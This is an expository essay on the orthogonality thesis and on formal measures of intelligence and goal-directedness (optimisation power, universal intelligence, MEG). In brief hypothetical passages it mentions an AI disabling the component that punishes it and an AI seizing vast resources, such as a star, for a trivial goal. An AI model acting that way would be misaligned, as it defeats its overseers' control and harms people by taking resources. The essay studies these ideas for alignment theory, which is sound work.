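An agent's intelligence affects which changes it makes to its goals, so the two don't vary independently. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis fails if it means that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is compatible with any environment. It still holds if it means that each combination is compatible with some environment, because an AI with no rivals to fear has no reason to bargain away its goal.

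### Cannon's objection

Bostrom calls the constraints behind his caveats weak. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2012) replies that at least two of them look strong. For any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex for it to have. Innumerable others undermine themselves, and an agent pursuing one of these can put itself at risk by editing its own mind or by ruining the surroundings it depends on.

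When Bostrom reused the passage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he dropped the word "weak". Cannon (2014), in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, considered this an improvement but argued that the qualifications still defeat Bostrom's basic point. Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, then proposed a replacement, in which the range of possible goals widens as intelligence becomes more complex. A simple mind can have only simple goals, while a complex mind can also have complex ones. Even a complex mind may be unable to have certain goals. For example, human intelligence is generally more complex than a butterfly's, but people may be incapable of having some of the goals that suit a butterfly.

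Bostrom's best reply is that a constraint can exclude infinitely many goals and still be weak. A rule against goals that take more than a million pages to write down would exclude infinitely many, but none that people care about. The limit on memory also becomes weaker as intelligence grows, so it matters least for the superintelligent agents that concern Bostrom. An agent can have a goal that undermines itself, even if it doesn't keep that goal for long. The butterfly example shows a limit of human anatomy, which another mind of equal complexity might not share.

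Cannon is right that "freely vary" is an overstatement, because an agent with little intelligence can't have arbitrarily complex goals. But he also accepts that intelligent minds could have a much wider variety of goals than experience with people and animals suggests, and Bostrom's warnings about AI depend on little more than that.

### Armstrong's narrower defence

Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower one. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He also sets aside the question of whether an agent could move from one combination of goal and intelligence to another. He then argues in three steps that highly intelligent agents can exist with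 more or less any other final goal.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No other agent does better by more than a fixed amount. AIXI cannot be computed, so he imagines asking a similar ideal agent to design an AI that could exist in the real world and would achieve some goal G. If the design succeeds, a highly intelligent agent with goal G is physically possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must believe that a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail, that a whole society would fail after a million years of trying, and that evolution could never produce one.

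An AI can serve a goal without having it. The ideal designer cares only about results, and may get better ones from an AI that wants something else. Jessica Taylor, who thinks that agents do not divide neatly into a part that changes with intelligence and a part that doesn't, gives an example in a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. Rewarding an AI only when it beats the video game Minecraft fails in practice, but rewarding it for exploring and finding resources makes it much more likely to win, even though it is pursuing something other than victory. Armstrong can answer that, under his informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. An AI that reliably wins then has winning as a goal, whatever its trainers rewarded. But this definition makes a goal a pattern in behaviour, which will not satisfy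 people who think of goals as something inside the agent.

Armstrong next argues that if people can build an AI with human-level abilities, they can give it an extremely wide range of goals. If the design has a separate utility function, they can replace it. If it doesn't, they can copy human beings, whose motives range from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers. People do even stranger things when somebody pays or threatens them. Armstrong therefore suggests building in a component that measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system if there isn't any. But people under threat also look for ways to remove the threat, so the machine will keep pursuing G only if the rest of the system can't disable that component.

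The last step concerns AI that exceeds the best human at almost everything. The process that creates such an AI might be able to give it only some goals, or might lead every such AI to the same few. Armstrong finds this convergence very unlikely, because designers who wanted an AI with goal G would do everything they could to prevent it.

He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If somebody built one, its owner could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who rejects the thesis must also hold that oracles are impossible. If the human-level AI didn't think of the best actions to ask about, it could ask the oracle which action would lead to the most paperclips,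 for example, since that is also a question about the world.

Armstrong accepts that these arguments don't prove the thesis for AIs that people could build. He also finds it more plausible that superintelligent AIs can't have some kinds of goals than that they would all converge on a few.

### Possibility, difficulty and likelihood

People also use the word "orthogonality" for claims about how hard an agent is to build or how likely it is to exist. Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal.

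Taylor interprets Yudkowsky's strong form as the claim that an agent's program should be roughly as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code that specifies its goal, plus a constant. If a planner takes 1,000,000 lines of code and a goal takes 200, the whole agent should take little more than 1,000,200. If it needed another 50,000 lines to stop the planner from misinterpreting or abandoning this particular goal, the strong form would be false. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because the agent could still exist.

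The chess program that plays to lose fits the strong form, because it differs from the original only in the sign of its scores. Reinforcement learning fits the strong form badly if Taylor is right about Minecraft, because some rewards produce capable agents much more readily than others. Taylor's comment suggests that some architecture may combine equally well with any goal, but that almost none of those in use do.

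Even if every level of intelligence can be combined with every goal, some combinations may be more likely than others. Suppose a shop sells 100 weak chess programs, 20 of which play to lose so that children can beat them, and 100 strong ones, only one of which plays to lose. Both aims are available at both strengths, but knowing a program's strength helps a buyer predict its aim. If all 200 programs played to win, strength and aim would be statistically independent, but the buyer could still be certain of the aim. So even if intelligence and goals are statistically independent, an intelligent agent's goal may be predictable. How predictable it is depends on who builds such agents and what they want.

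*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but disputes that training and competition would be likely to produce one. As an AI learns more physics, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new terms. The essay argues that this uses up computation, which would give an advantage to rivals that simply pursue greater intelligence. But it doesn't estimate how much computation this takes. If it takes a millionth of the AI's total, a day's head start could easily outweigh the disadvantage.

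### The cost of switching goals

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, distinguishes choosing any goal when designing a system from switching between goals while the system runs. Switching is easy if the system's world model, planner and reward function are separate. The world model predicts the consequences of actions, the reward function ranks those consequences, and the planner finds the best plan. Replacing the reward function gives the system a new goal and leaves its knowledge intact.

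Millidge argues that this flexibility takes a lot of computation because the system has to plan at every step. Many reinforcement learning systems avoid this by learning directly which action to take in each situation, so the heavy computation happens during training. Suppose a delivery robot uses 100 units of computation to plan a trip. Learning a fixed route takes 10,000 units, but following it takes only 1. The fixed route uses less total computation after about 100 trips, but it's useless if the customer moves.

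A system can save even more energy by learning only the facts that matter for its current reward, but it then cannot recover the others when the reward changes. Djordjevic's lookup table would have avoided this problem, but it used more energy than the rule learner.

Millidge therefore expects real systems to lie somewhere between complete flexibility and complete specialisation. Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. This is correct, but it doesn't affect the argument about the resources flexibility requires. Another reader suggested that large models trained on human data are orthogonal in a limited way, since they can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have.

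### Two axes and an arrow

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of goal and intelligence can exist, whereas the direction-and-magnitude argument is about what an existing agent's goal and limits each contribute to its behaviour. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, conflates the two. He says that intelligence determines how effective an agent is and values determine which goals it pursues, treats this as the orthogonality thesis, and denies that it applies to large language models. Such a model chooses each word for its plausibility in context, and because it learned from human writing, plausible answers tend to be both correct and morally acceptable.

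If that is right, knowledge and values shape a language model's output together, so we can't assign the direction to one and the magnitude to the other. But Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because a different system might combine equal intelligence with other goals. Heylighen also argues that an agent with a single utility function would have more possibilities to evaluate than any physical computer could handle, which does threaten the thesis. This is a problem only for an agent that tries to evaluate them all, whereas the bounded agents that Ortega and Braun describe try a few options and keep the best.

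The orthogonality thesis and the claim that goals set direction while capability sets magnitude do not entail each other. Suppose gardeners exist with every level of skill and every preference between tomatoes and beans, but the unskilled ones all mistake bean seedlings for weeds. Every combination of goal and skill exists, as Bostrom's thesis requires, yet a lack of skill changes the direction of the gardeners' results, shifting them towards tomatoes.

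If every agent followed the exponential policy exactly, but a law of nature prevented any agent with β above 1 from wanting the second of three actions, U would still set the direction and β the magnitude in every agent that existed. Bostrom's thesis would be false, however, because no agent with β = 3 could want the second action. The formula gives a policy for such an agent, but to conclude that the agent could exist, one must assume that every combination of U and β is possible, which is what Bostrom's thesis is meant to establish.

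Different evidence also counts against the orthogonality thesis and the separation of direction from magnitude. If a chess program that plays to lose started playing to win whenever its owner gave it more time, its resources would be affecting its direction, which would count against the separation. Bostrom's thesis would survive as long as some other program could play to lose at the same strength. To refute Bostrom, a critic has to show that a great many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible for any agent.

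Later in his paper, Bostrom makes a conditional claim close to the direction-and-magnitude argument. If designers manage to give an agent a stable goal, he writes, one can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that greater intelligence will make it more resourceful. The orthogonality thesis doesn't guarantee that designers will succeed.

When the direction-and-magnitude argument is about a single agent over time, it is closer to Millidge's switching of goals than to Bostrom's thesis. Changing U in the exponential formula doesn't change β, so the direction changes while the magnitude stays the same. But if a delivery robot has learned only one route, giving it a new address reduces its magnitude too, because it can't deliver anything until it learns another route, even though it still has the same motor and computer.

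The vertical axis of Bostrom's graph is also narrower than magnitude, because it covers planning skill but not money, energy or tools. A chess master who is completely paralysed and can't signal a move has a magnitude of zero, but still has high intelligence and a definite goal on Bostrom's graph.

The two pictures also differ for a system with no intelligence. With perpendicular axes, the line for zero intelligence contains a separate point for every goal, so one mindless system could have the goal of winning at chess and another the goal of losing. With arrows, all mindless systems are the same, because an arrow of length zero has no direction.

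Bostrom's caveats make his graph more like the arrow. If a system needs memory to hold a complex goal and processing power to connect that goal to its decisions, a system with neither cannot have a complex goal. A design that stores its goal in n bits can represent at most 2ⁿ goals, which is about a billion for 30 bits, eight for 3 bits and one for 0 bits. The graph therefore narrows to a point at zero capability, where the arrow has no length and so no direction.

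But the range of possible goals narrows gradually as capability falls, and complex goals disappear first. The exponential formula doesn't capture this, because it includes the resources needed to act on a goal but not the memory needed to store it. In the formula, an agent with β = 0.001 can have a utility function that ranks a million outcomes, and it loses its direction only when β is exactly zero. An agent with little memory may be unable to store most goals, however much energy and time it has.

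## Formal measures of capability and the role they give to goals

The arrow's length and Bostrom's graph both represent capability as a quantity. Computer scientists and AI theorists have proposed several formulas for it, usually calling it intelligence. If capability is independent of goals, a good formula should give the same number to equally skilled agents with different goals. The two chess programs that share their machinery, one playing to win and the other to lose, can be used to test whether a formula does this.

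### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure depends on how small a target an agent hits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from all the outcomes that could have happened and counts those that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number ranked at least as high as the actual one).

If some outcomes are likelier than others when no agent interferes, their probabilities replace the count.

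Suppose a machine has ten switches and therefore 1,024 settings, all equally likely if nobody touches them. If an agent brings about its fourth-favourite setting, only 4 of the 1,024 settings are at least as good by its ranking. That is 1 in 256, so the agent scores 8 bits of optimisation power. If the ranking is reversed, the same setting is fourth from the bottom, so 1,021 settings are at least as good and the score is log₂(1,024/1,021), or about 0.004 bits. Optimisation power therefore gives a magnitude only after somebody has chosen a direction, which here is the ranking of settings.

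The score can't fall below zero, however bad the outcome. A process that steadily pushes a utility function down is optimising the negative of that function, as a commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* points out, so its power isn't negative. The two chess programs can pass the test if an observer scores each by its own ranking. If random play wins and loses equally often, a forced win and a forced loss are equally rare and score the same number of bits.

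But an observer has to know the ranking in advance, because any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits on a ranking that puts that exact sequence first. Yudkowsky raises this problem in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from October 2008, and answers that attributing a goal to something must improve predictions enough to justify the added assumption. An observer uses some of the evidence to work out what a mind wants and some to work out how powerful it is. Describing the mind by its wants and power is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of everything else. A coin that always lands heads doesn't meet this condition, since "it always lands heads" is just as short a description and doesn't require attributing wants to the coin.

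Luck also affects the score. A blind draw from the 1,024 settings scores 1.44 bits on average, and one draw in 256 scores 8 bits or more.

The goal also limits how high the score can go. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI that wants only to prevent a coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power a search of the universe for any sign that it was tricked. It still scores slightly less than 1 bit, because a little over half of the outcomes would have satisfied it. Likewise, an agent that cares about only one of the ten switches can't score more than 1 bit, although it may be able to set all ten. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low capability. The inverse temperature β in the theory of bounded choice avoids this limit but still needs a utility function with a fixed scale.

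### Dividing by resources

Optimisation power also depends on advantages that have little to do with intelligence. In another comment's example, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account then has far more optimisation power than Einstein.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* already suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Yudkowsky had heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and objected that these are resources the system uses. Natural selection produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but Yudkowsky calls natural selection stupid by human standards because it used so much time and material.

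Dividing bits by the number of tries makes random search look less intelligent the longer it runs. An agent that tries settings at random needs about 256 tries to hit a target of 1 in 256, which scores 8/256 ≈ 0.031 bits per try. It needs about 512 tries to hit a target of 1 in 512, which scores only 9/512 ≈ 0.018. Comparing agents on equal budgets avoids this, but the ranking may depend on the budget, since one agent may do better with ten tries and another with a thousand. Someone also has to decide how much a resource like a password counts for, since it takes up only a few bytes but can be very useful.

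### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, from 2007, covers a vast range of tasks, so one easy goal or one lucky password matters much less. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, summarises their idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any computable process that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with the total reward never exceeding 1. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the formula as

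Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones.

AIXI, the ideal agent that Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis starts from, has the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, weights each by the same rule, 2 to the minus length, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. A computable version called AIXItl searches only programs up to a certain length and running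 time. Even with a length limit of 100 bits, it has to search more than 10³⁰ programs at every step.

No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, so an arrow whose length was Υ would have a maximum length. Hutter uses a chess example to show that this limit may mean little. If perfect play has an intelligence of I = 1, replacing I with 1/(1 − I) gives a scale that has no upper limit but ranks the players in the same order. An improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 on the original scale becomes one from 10 to 100 on the new one. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but notes that a tiny advantage on it could decide which of two agents survives.

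### Whose goal the reward expresses

Legg and Hutter's formula represents the goal as a reward from the environment and leaves out the agent's own goal. Suppose an agent can switch a lamp on or off at each of ten steps. One environment gives a reward of 0.1 for every step with the lamp on, and another gives 0.1 for every step with it off. A learner starts with the lamp off and switches it on if it gets no reward. A light-lover keeps the lamp on because it likes light, and a jammed switch keeps it on because it is stuck.

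| Agent | Reward if light pays | Reward if darkness pays | Score if both programs take 3 bits | Score if they take 3 and 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.238 | 0.113 |
| Light-lover | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Jammed switch | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The light-lover might be a brilliant engineer who could rewire a city to keep the lamp on, but in these two environments it scores the same as the jammed switch. It would outscore the switch in environments where lighting the lamp is difficult and rewarded, but it would still lose points wherever darkness is rewarded. An agent that avoided reward as expertly as AIXI seeks it would have the lowest score, for the same reason that a spectator who counts wins thinks a program playing to lose is hopeless.

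Υ measures how well an agent serves goals that come from outside it, and an agent can score well only if it adopts them. An intelligent agent with its own goals might pursue reward if a high score would help it get what it wanted. But the sum also includes countless environments in which reward does not help the agent get what it wants.

Hutter thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to define rationality without a goal, which is a good reason to include one in the formula. He also observes that behaviour people once thought irrational often makes sense once they find the right goal. The behaviour of many agents with a low Υ could also make sense given the right goal.

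The weights also affect the scores, because they depend on program length, which varies with the language used. Hibbard (2008) shows that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of language. The last column of the table supposes a language in which the environment that rewards darkness takes 10 bits instead of 3. The jammed switch then outscores the learner, although both behave as before. AIXI is certain to score highest only if its programs and the measure use the same language.

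Weighting all environments equally would not solve this. Hibbard also proves a "no free lunch" result for a version of the measure with finite machines. The general idea is that for every environment that rewards light in some situation, another rewards darkness in the same situation. If all environments count equally, the gains and losses cancel and every agent has the same average reward. On this kind of measure, agents differ in capability only because some ways of assigning rewards count for more than others.

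Critics of a single scale object to the weighting in principle. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts researchers who consider intelligence one universal capacity with pluralists, who think it consists of many capacities tied to particular surroundings. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. This works very well on bare ground but would work badly in a forest, where animals do better with landmarks. Whether the ant outscores a forest animal depends on how much weight the scale gives each habitat. Pluralists add that even an abstract target such as "maximise utility" contains assumptions about what counts as utility.

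A defender can reply that some weighting is better than none, and that an agent that does well in both desert and forest deserves a higher score than either specialist. This supports ranking the generalist above the specialists, but it doesn't show how to rank the two specialists against each other.

### Telling the agent what to pursue

Goertzel separates goals from environments. In his version, the agent receives a goal as an extra input, and its reward depends on how well it achieves that goal. Its "pragmatic general intelligence" is

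Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T),

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. The weight of each environment is ν, and γ is the weight of each goal within it. The factor τ is 1 if the period is a sensible one over which to judge the goal and 0 if it isn't, and V is the expected reward.

Suppose a test has one environment, a lamp, and two equally weighted goals, "lit" and "dark", and that complete success scores 1. An obedient agent that can do either scores 1. An agent that only wants the lamp lit scores ½, because it ignores the instruction to keep the lamp dark. If the tester puts all the weight on "lit", both agents score 1. A tester can therefore measure how good an agent is at getting what it wants if they know what that is. Otherwise, they may still mistake unwillingness for inability.

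Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides each reward by the resources the agent used to get it. This can produce strange rankings. A brick beside an unlit lamp achieves the goal "dark" perfectly and "lit" not at all. If it uses 0.01 units of energy for each goal, it scores ½ ÷ 0.01 = 50. A robot that achieves both goals using 10 units for each scores 0.1. As an alternative, Goertzel treats saving time, memory and energy as further objectives to balance against success. The robot then does better on success and the brick on saving energy, with no single number to rank them.

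He measures breadth separately, as the entropy of an agent's success across different contexts. An agent that does equally well at eight equally weighted tasks has a breadth of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that succeeds at only one task has a breadth of 0. The calculation divides by total success, so an agent that achieves 1 per cent of each task is as broad as one that achieves them all. Breadth and strength can therefore vary independently, but neither is a complete measure of capability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that the ability to achieve many goals in many environments can't be reduced to a single quantity except arbitrarily. It points out that AI systems combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others.

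*Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives a related formula that includes the agent's limits. Someone chooses a utility function for the task, and this function gives every policy a value across a set of environments. The best agent for a given machine is the policy with the highest value among those the machine can run. If the machine fails to produce an action in time, it takes a default action.

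This comes close to the argument that goals set the direction and limits set the scale. The utility function ranks the policies, and the machine determines which of them are available. Switching to a machine that can run every policy the old one could, and more, cannot lower the best achievable value, but the best policy may be very different. A slow chess computer might do best by memorising openings, and a fast one by searching.

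### Counting policies instead of outcomes

Optimisation power gives an agent credit for a lucky result. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore also suggests asking how improbably good a plan is, judged by its expected utility. Someone who wins the lottery then gets credit only for buying a ticket, which loses money on average. For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well on U as π).

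If one random policy in a million does as well, the agent scores about 20 bits.

An observer can use the same score to guess what the agent wants. A good guess makes the agent's policy look rare, but it should also be simple, since an elaborate enough goal could fit any policy. If K(U) is the number of bits needed to describe U, the best guess is the goal with the highest g(π | U) − K(U). In terms of probability, each bit of rarity doubles a goal's chances and each bit of description halves them.

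Suppose a robot makes 30 yes-or-no choices, and only one random policy in a million keeps a lamp lit as well as the robot does, which is a rarity of about 20 bits. If the goal "keep the lamp lit" takes 6 bits to describe, its net value is 20 − 6 = 14 bits. The goal "make exactly these 30 choices" has a rarity of 30 bits but also takes about 30 bits to describe, so its net value is about 0. The lamp goal is therefore about 2¹⁴, or 16,000, times as probable.

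This works only with a suitable definition of a random policy. Suppose the robot runs a 500-bit program and makes 1,000 choices. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, the goal "do whatever this program does" has a net value of 1,000 − 500 = 500. The lamp goal might by then have a rarity of 300 bits and a net value of 294. The empty explanation therefore scores higher, and the gap grows as the robot makes more choices.

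The remedy is to make policies with short programs more probable. The robot's own policy then has a rarity of no more than about 500 bits, so the empty explanation gains nothing. On a stricter definition in the same spirit, an agent has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and some set of beliefs meet the following condition. Every policy that does at least as well, judged by those beliefs, must have a complexity of at least

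C(U) + D + g,

where C(U) is the complexity of the goal and D measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point. If the goal takes 20 bits, the beliefs take 30 and the simplest policy that does as well takes 400, then g can be as high as 350.

Nobody has to supply a goal for this calculation, because finding one that fits is part of the definition. If playing to lose well takes as complex a policy as playing to win, the two chess programs should score about the same, because reversing a goal adds only a few bits to its description. But the problem of the coin remains, since a superintelligent agent that only wants to hold down a button scores almost nothing when a very simple policy can do that equally well. Dividing an agent's success by the most its own skill would allow removes this penalty, but the result would measure how hard the agent tries instead of how capable it is.

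### What almost any goal requires

An observer can sometimes recognise skill without knowing its purpose. *Optimization* imagines explorers who find alien machinery in space that contains flexible superconducting cables. They can admire the cables as a solution for carrying electricity without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

One could measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves the instrumental goals that almost any final goal would give it, such as getting energy and learning how things work. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would not score lower for failing to make staples. It would score about the same as a staple-maker with the same abilities, since both would build power stations and study metallurgy. They would still differ in their final goals, and so in what they finally did with the metal.

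Some goals still affect the score, so an intelligent agent can score low because of what it wants. An impatient agent takes what it can now and never builds the power station. One that wants to shut itself down as soon as possible has no use for electricity.

Not all of the remaining differences between agents are differences in goals, because some changes to an agent just make it worse at getting anything. Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two rooms and will stay for good in the one it enters. If it values the left room at 3 and the right room at 5, it should value the fork at 5, since it can choose the better room. Lowering the right room's value to 1 gives the agent a new goal, and the fork should then be worth 3. But raising only the fork's value to 9, with the rooms still at 3 and 5, doesn't give the agent a new goal. On its way to the fork, it would now turn down a side door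 worth 7 and end up with 5. To identify an agent's goal, an observer therefore has to work out which of the agent's assigned values are free to vary and which follow from the others.

### Intelligence without a goal

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to leave goals out. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce from different inputs and C is the length in bits of its complete description, including its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other.

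Choi compares multiplying with a table and multiplying with an algorithm. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits turns the table into an 800-bit algorithm that can multiply numbers of any length. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible pairs of 100-digit numbers, so the algorithm's density for them is about 664/800, or 0.83. For 1,000-digit numbers it is 8.3. A larger table would need more storage for every new answer, so its density would fall. In Choi's terms, a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain does, and otherwise it may only be memorising.

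Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the measure I captures the computational capacity behind goal achievement, so nobody needs to specify the goals. The formula also has no term for correctness. Choi calls a system that generalises widely but gets things wrong a "powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer" rather than unintelligent. The chess programs have nearly the same density because their descriptions differ only in the sign of the scores, and an observer doesn't need to know which one plays to lose.

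But a formula that ignores what outputs are for also gives useless outputs high scores. Suppose a 50-bit program repeats its input. Given 200 digits, it has as many possible outputs as there are pairs of 100-digit numbers, so its density is 664/50 ≈ 13, about 16 times that of the multiplication algorithm. Its density also grows without limit as the input gets longer. Choi could fairly reply that this program knows how to copy, but denying that it knows how to multiply requires saying which answers are right.

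Choi's abstract explains knowing a domain as the ability to produce correct outputs across an unbounded range of inputs. Choi also concedes that a truly random source technically meets the mathematical criterion, and uses correctness to determine whether a system's capacity is directed at a domain.

A standard of correctness works like a simple utility function, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once the measure includes a standard of winning, the program that plays to lose fails, just as the light-lover fails when darkness is rewarded. Choi accepts that correctness is always relative to a domain. In some number systems, for example, 1 + 1 = 0. The density formula is independent of goals, but the claim that a system knows chess or multiplication depends on a standard that someone has chosen, which need not be the system's own goal.

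Choi's account of how a system works also contains a much weaker kind of goal. A man who can only add works out 3 × 4 by adding 3 repeatedly and keeping count, and he stops when the count reaches 4. Choi describes this check as signalling whether he has reached the goal. But if he misread the 4 as a 5, he would stop at 15 after the same kind of check. The calculation needs a stopping point, which can exist without any preference about the world.

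Even a measure of correct prediction depends on goals, because somebody has to choose which predictions count. Farmers will rate a forecaster who is excellent on rain but hopeless on wind more highly than sailors will. Correctness can still seem free of goals because people with very different aims often share a standard. A farmer hoping for rain and a couple hoping for a dry wedding should want the same forecast. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that there is only one reality against which to check predictions. Minds that predict well therefore tend to agree, while minds that are good at steering events may steer towards different places.

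## Measuring how hard a system pursues a goal, apart from its skill

Suppose a gardener with poor tools works all summer and harvests 3 kilos of tomatoes and 4 of beans. A neighbour with better tools could have harvested 6 and 8, but works only half the summer and also ends up with 3 and 4. The arrows for their work have the same angle and the same length of 5, although only the first gardener did everything possible.

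To separate how hard an agent pursues a goal from how skilled it is, we need three parts instead of two: the goal, the agent's level of skill, and the degree to which it applies that skill to the goal. Some researchers call the third part "goal-directedness". Despite the name, it is a magnitude, because an agent can have more or less of it whatever its goal. In the picture of the arrow, the goal sets the angle, skill and resources set the maximum length, and goal-directedness is the fraction of that length the agent reaches.

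### Trying and failing

People often attribute a goal to a system because they expect it to succeed. They say AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is trying to win because this lets them predict that it will win. In *Focus*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adamShimi (2020) points out that AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, without trying any less to win. A bad human player also usually loses despite trying to win.

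adamShimi therefore proposes measuring focus, which is how much a system is trying to achieve a given goal. The goal is a set of states, such as all the positions in which the program has won. Imagine giving a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others, and training programs on that reward by reinforcement learning. The resulting programs all count as fully focused, including the weak ones whose training stopped early. The focus of any other system depends on how far its policy is from the nearest of these. A system that would choose a different move from the nearest trained program in 5 of 100 positions is more focused than one that would do so in 40.

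It is hard to set the minimum amount of training. Any policy could be the starting point of a training run, so if no training were required, every policy would count as fully focused on every goal. adamShimi first suggested that the learner should have updated its estimates for every state at least once. But such a learner has information that a system new to the environment lacks. If someone who loves sweet things bites into an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter, comparing them with that learner would count the bite as a lapse of focus. adamShimi accepted this criticism and came to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right way to define focus.

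Undemanding goals also make focus harder to measure. A robot that fetches bananas is as focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess" as it is on fetching bananas, and every system is fully focused on ending up in some state. adamShimi would give such goals less weight. Two demanding goals can also require nearly the same behaviour. Suppose 1,000 rooms form a row, and an agent can step into the next room or go back to the first. An agent that wants to visit room 500 as often as possible and one that wants to do the same for room 501 need to act differently only in room 500, so each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal.

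In a comment on *Focus*, a researcher who writes as xuan divides an agent's limits into competence and effort. One agent may search well but only briefly, while another searches badly but for so long that it finds the right answer anyway. The inverse temperature β in the theory of bounded choice doesn't distinguish competence from effort. An agent that can make only two random draws has the same β as one that could make six but stops after two.

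### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates the comparison policies directly from a utility function, which avoids the question of how much training is enough. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on Dennett's idea of judging a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. In the paper's simplest example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, which sees where the cheese is and then moves left or right. The calculation has four steps.

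1. Choose a candidate utility function. Here, the mouse gets +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, from −1 to 1, find the most random policy that achieves it. An average of 0.6 requires moving towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The most random way to do this is to be equally reliable on both sides.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the real mouse's moves. Score the predictions by the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the move the mouse made, and keep the best score.
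4. Subtract the score for guessing at random.

The second step models a mouse at every level of success by choosing the most random policy that achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. If the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats.

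| Mouse's behaviour | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for cheese, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves towards it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.02 |
| Always moves left | 50% | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always moves left is completely predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help anyone predict it, so it scores 0.

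MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function U to aU + b leaves the score unchanged for any a except 0. For a single decision, the policies in the second step are the exponential policies from the theory of bounded choice, with a uniform default and every possible β. If U is doubled, the best prediction uses half the β. If β were fixed at 1, the predictions for the mouse that always gets the cheese would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem keener on the cheese when only the units had changed.

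The number a can also be negative, so the mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always gets it. By this measure, a chess program that plays to lose can be just as goal-directed towards winning as one that plays to win. MEG therefore doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random.

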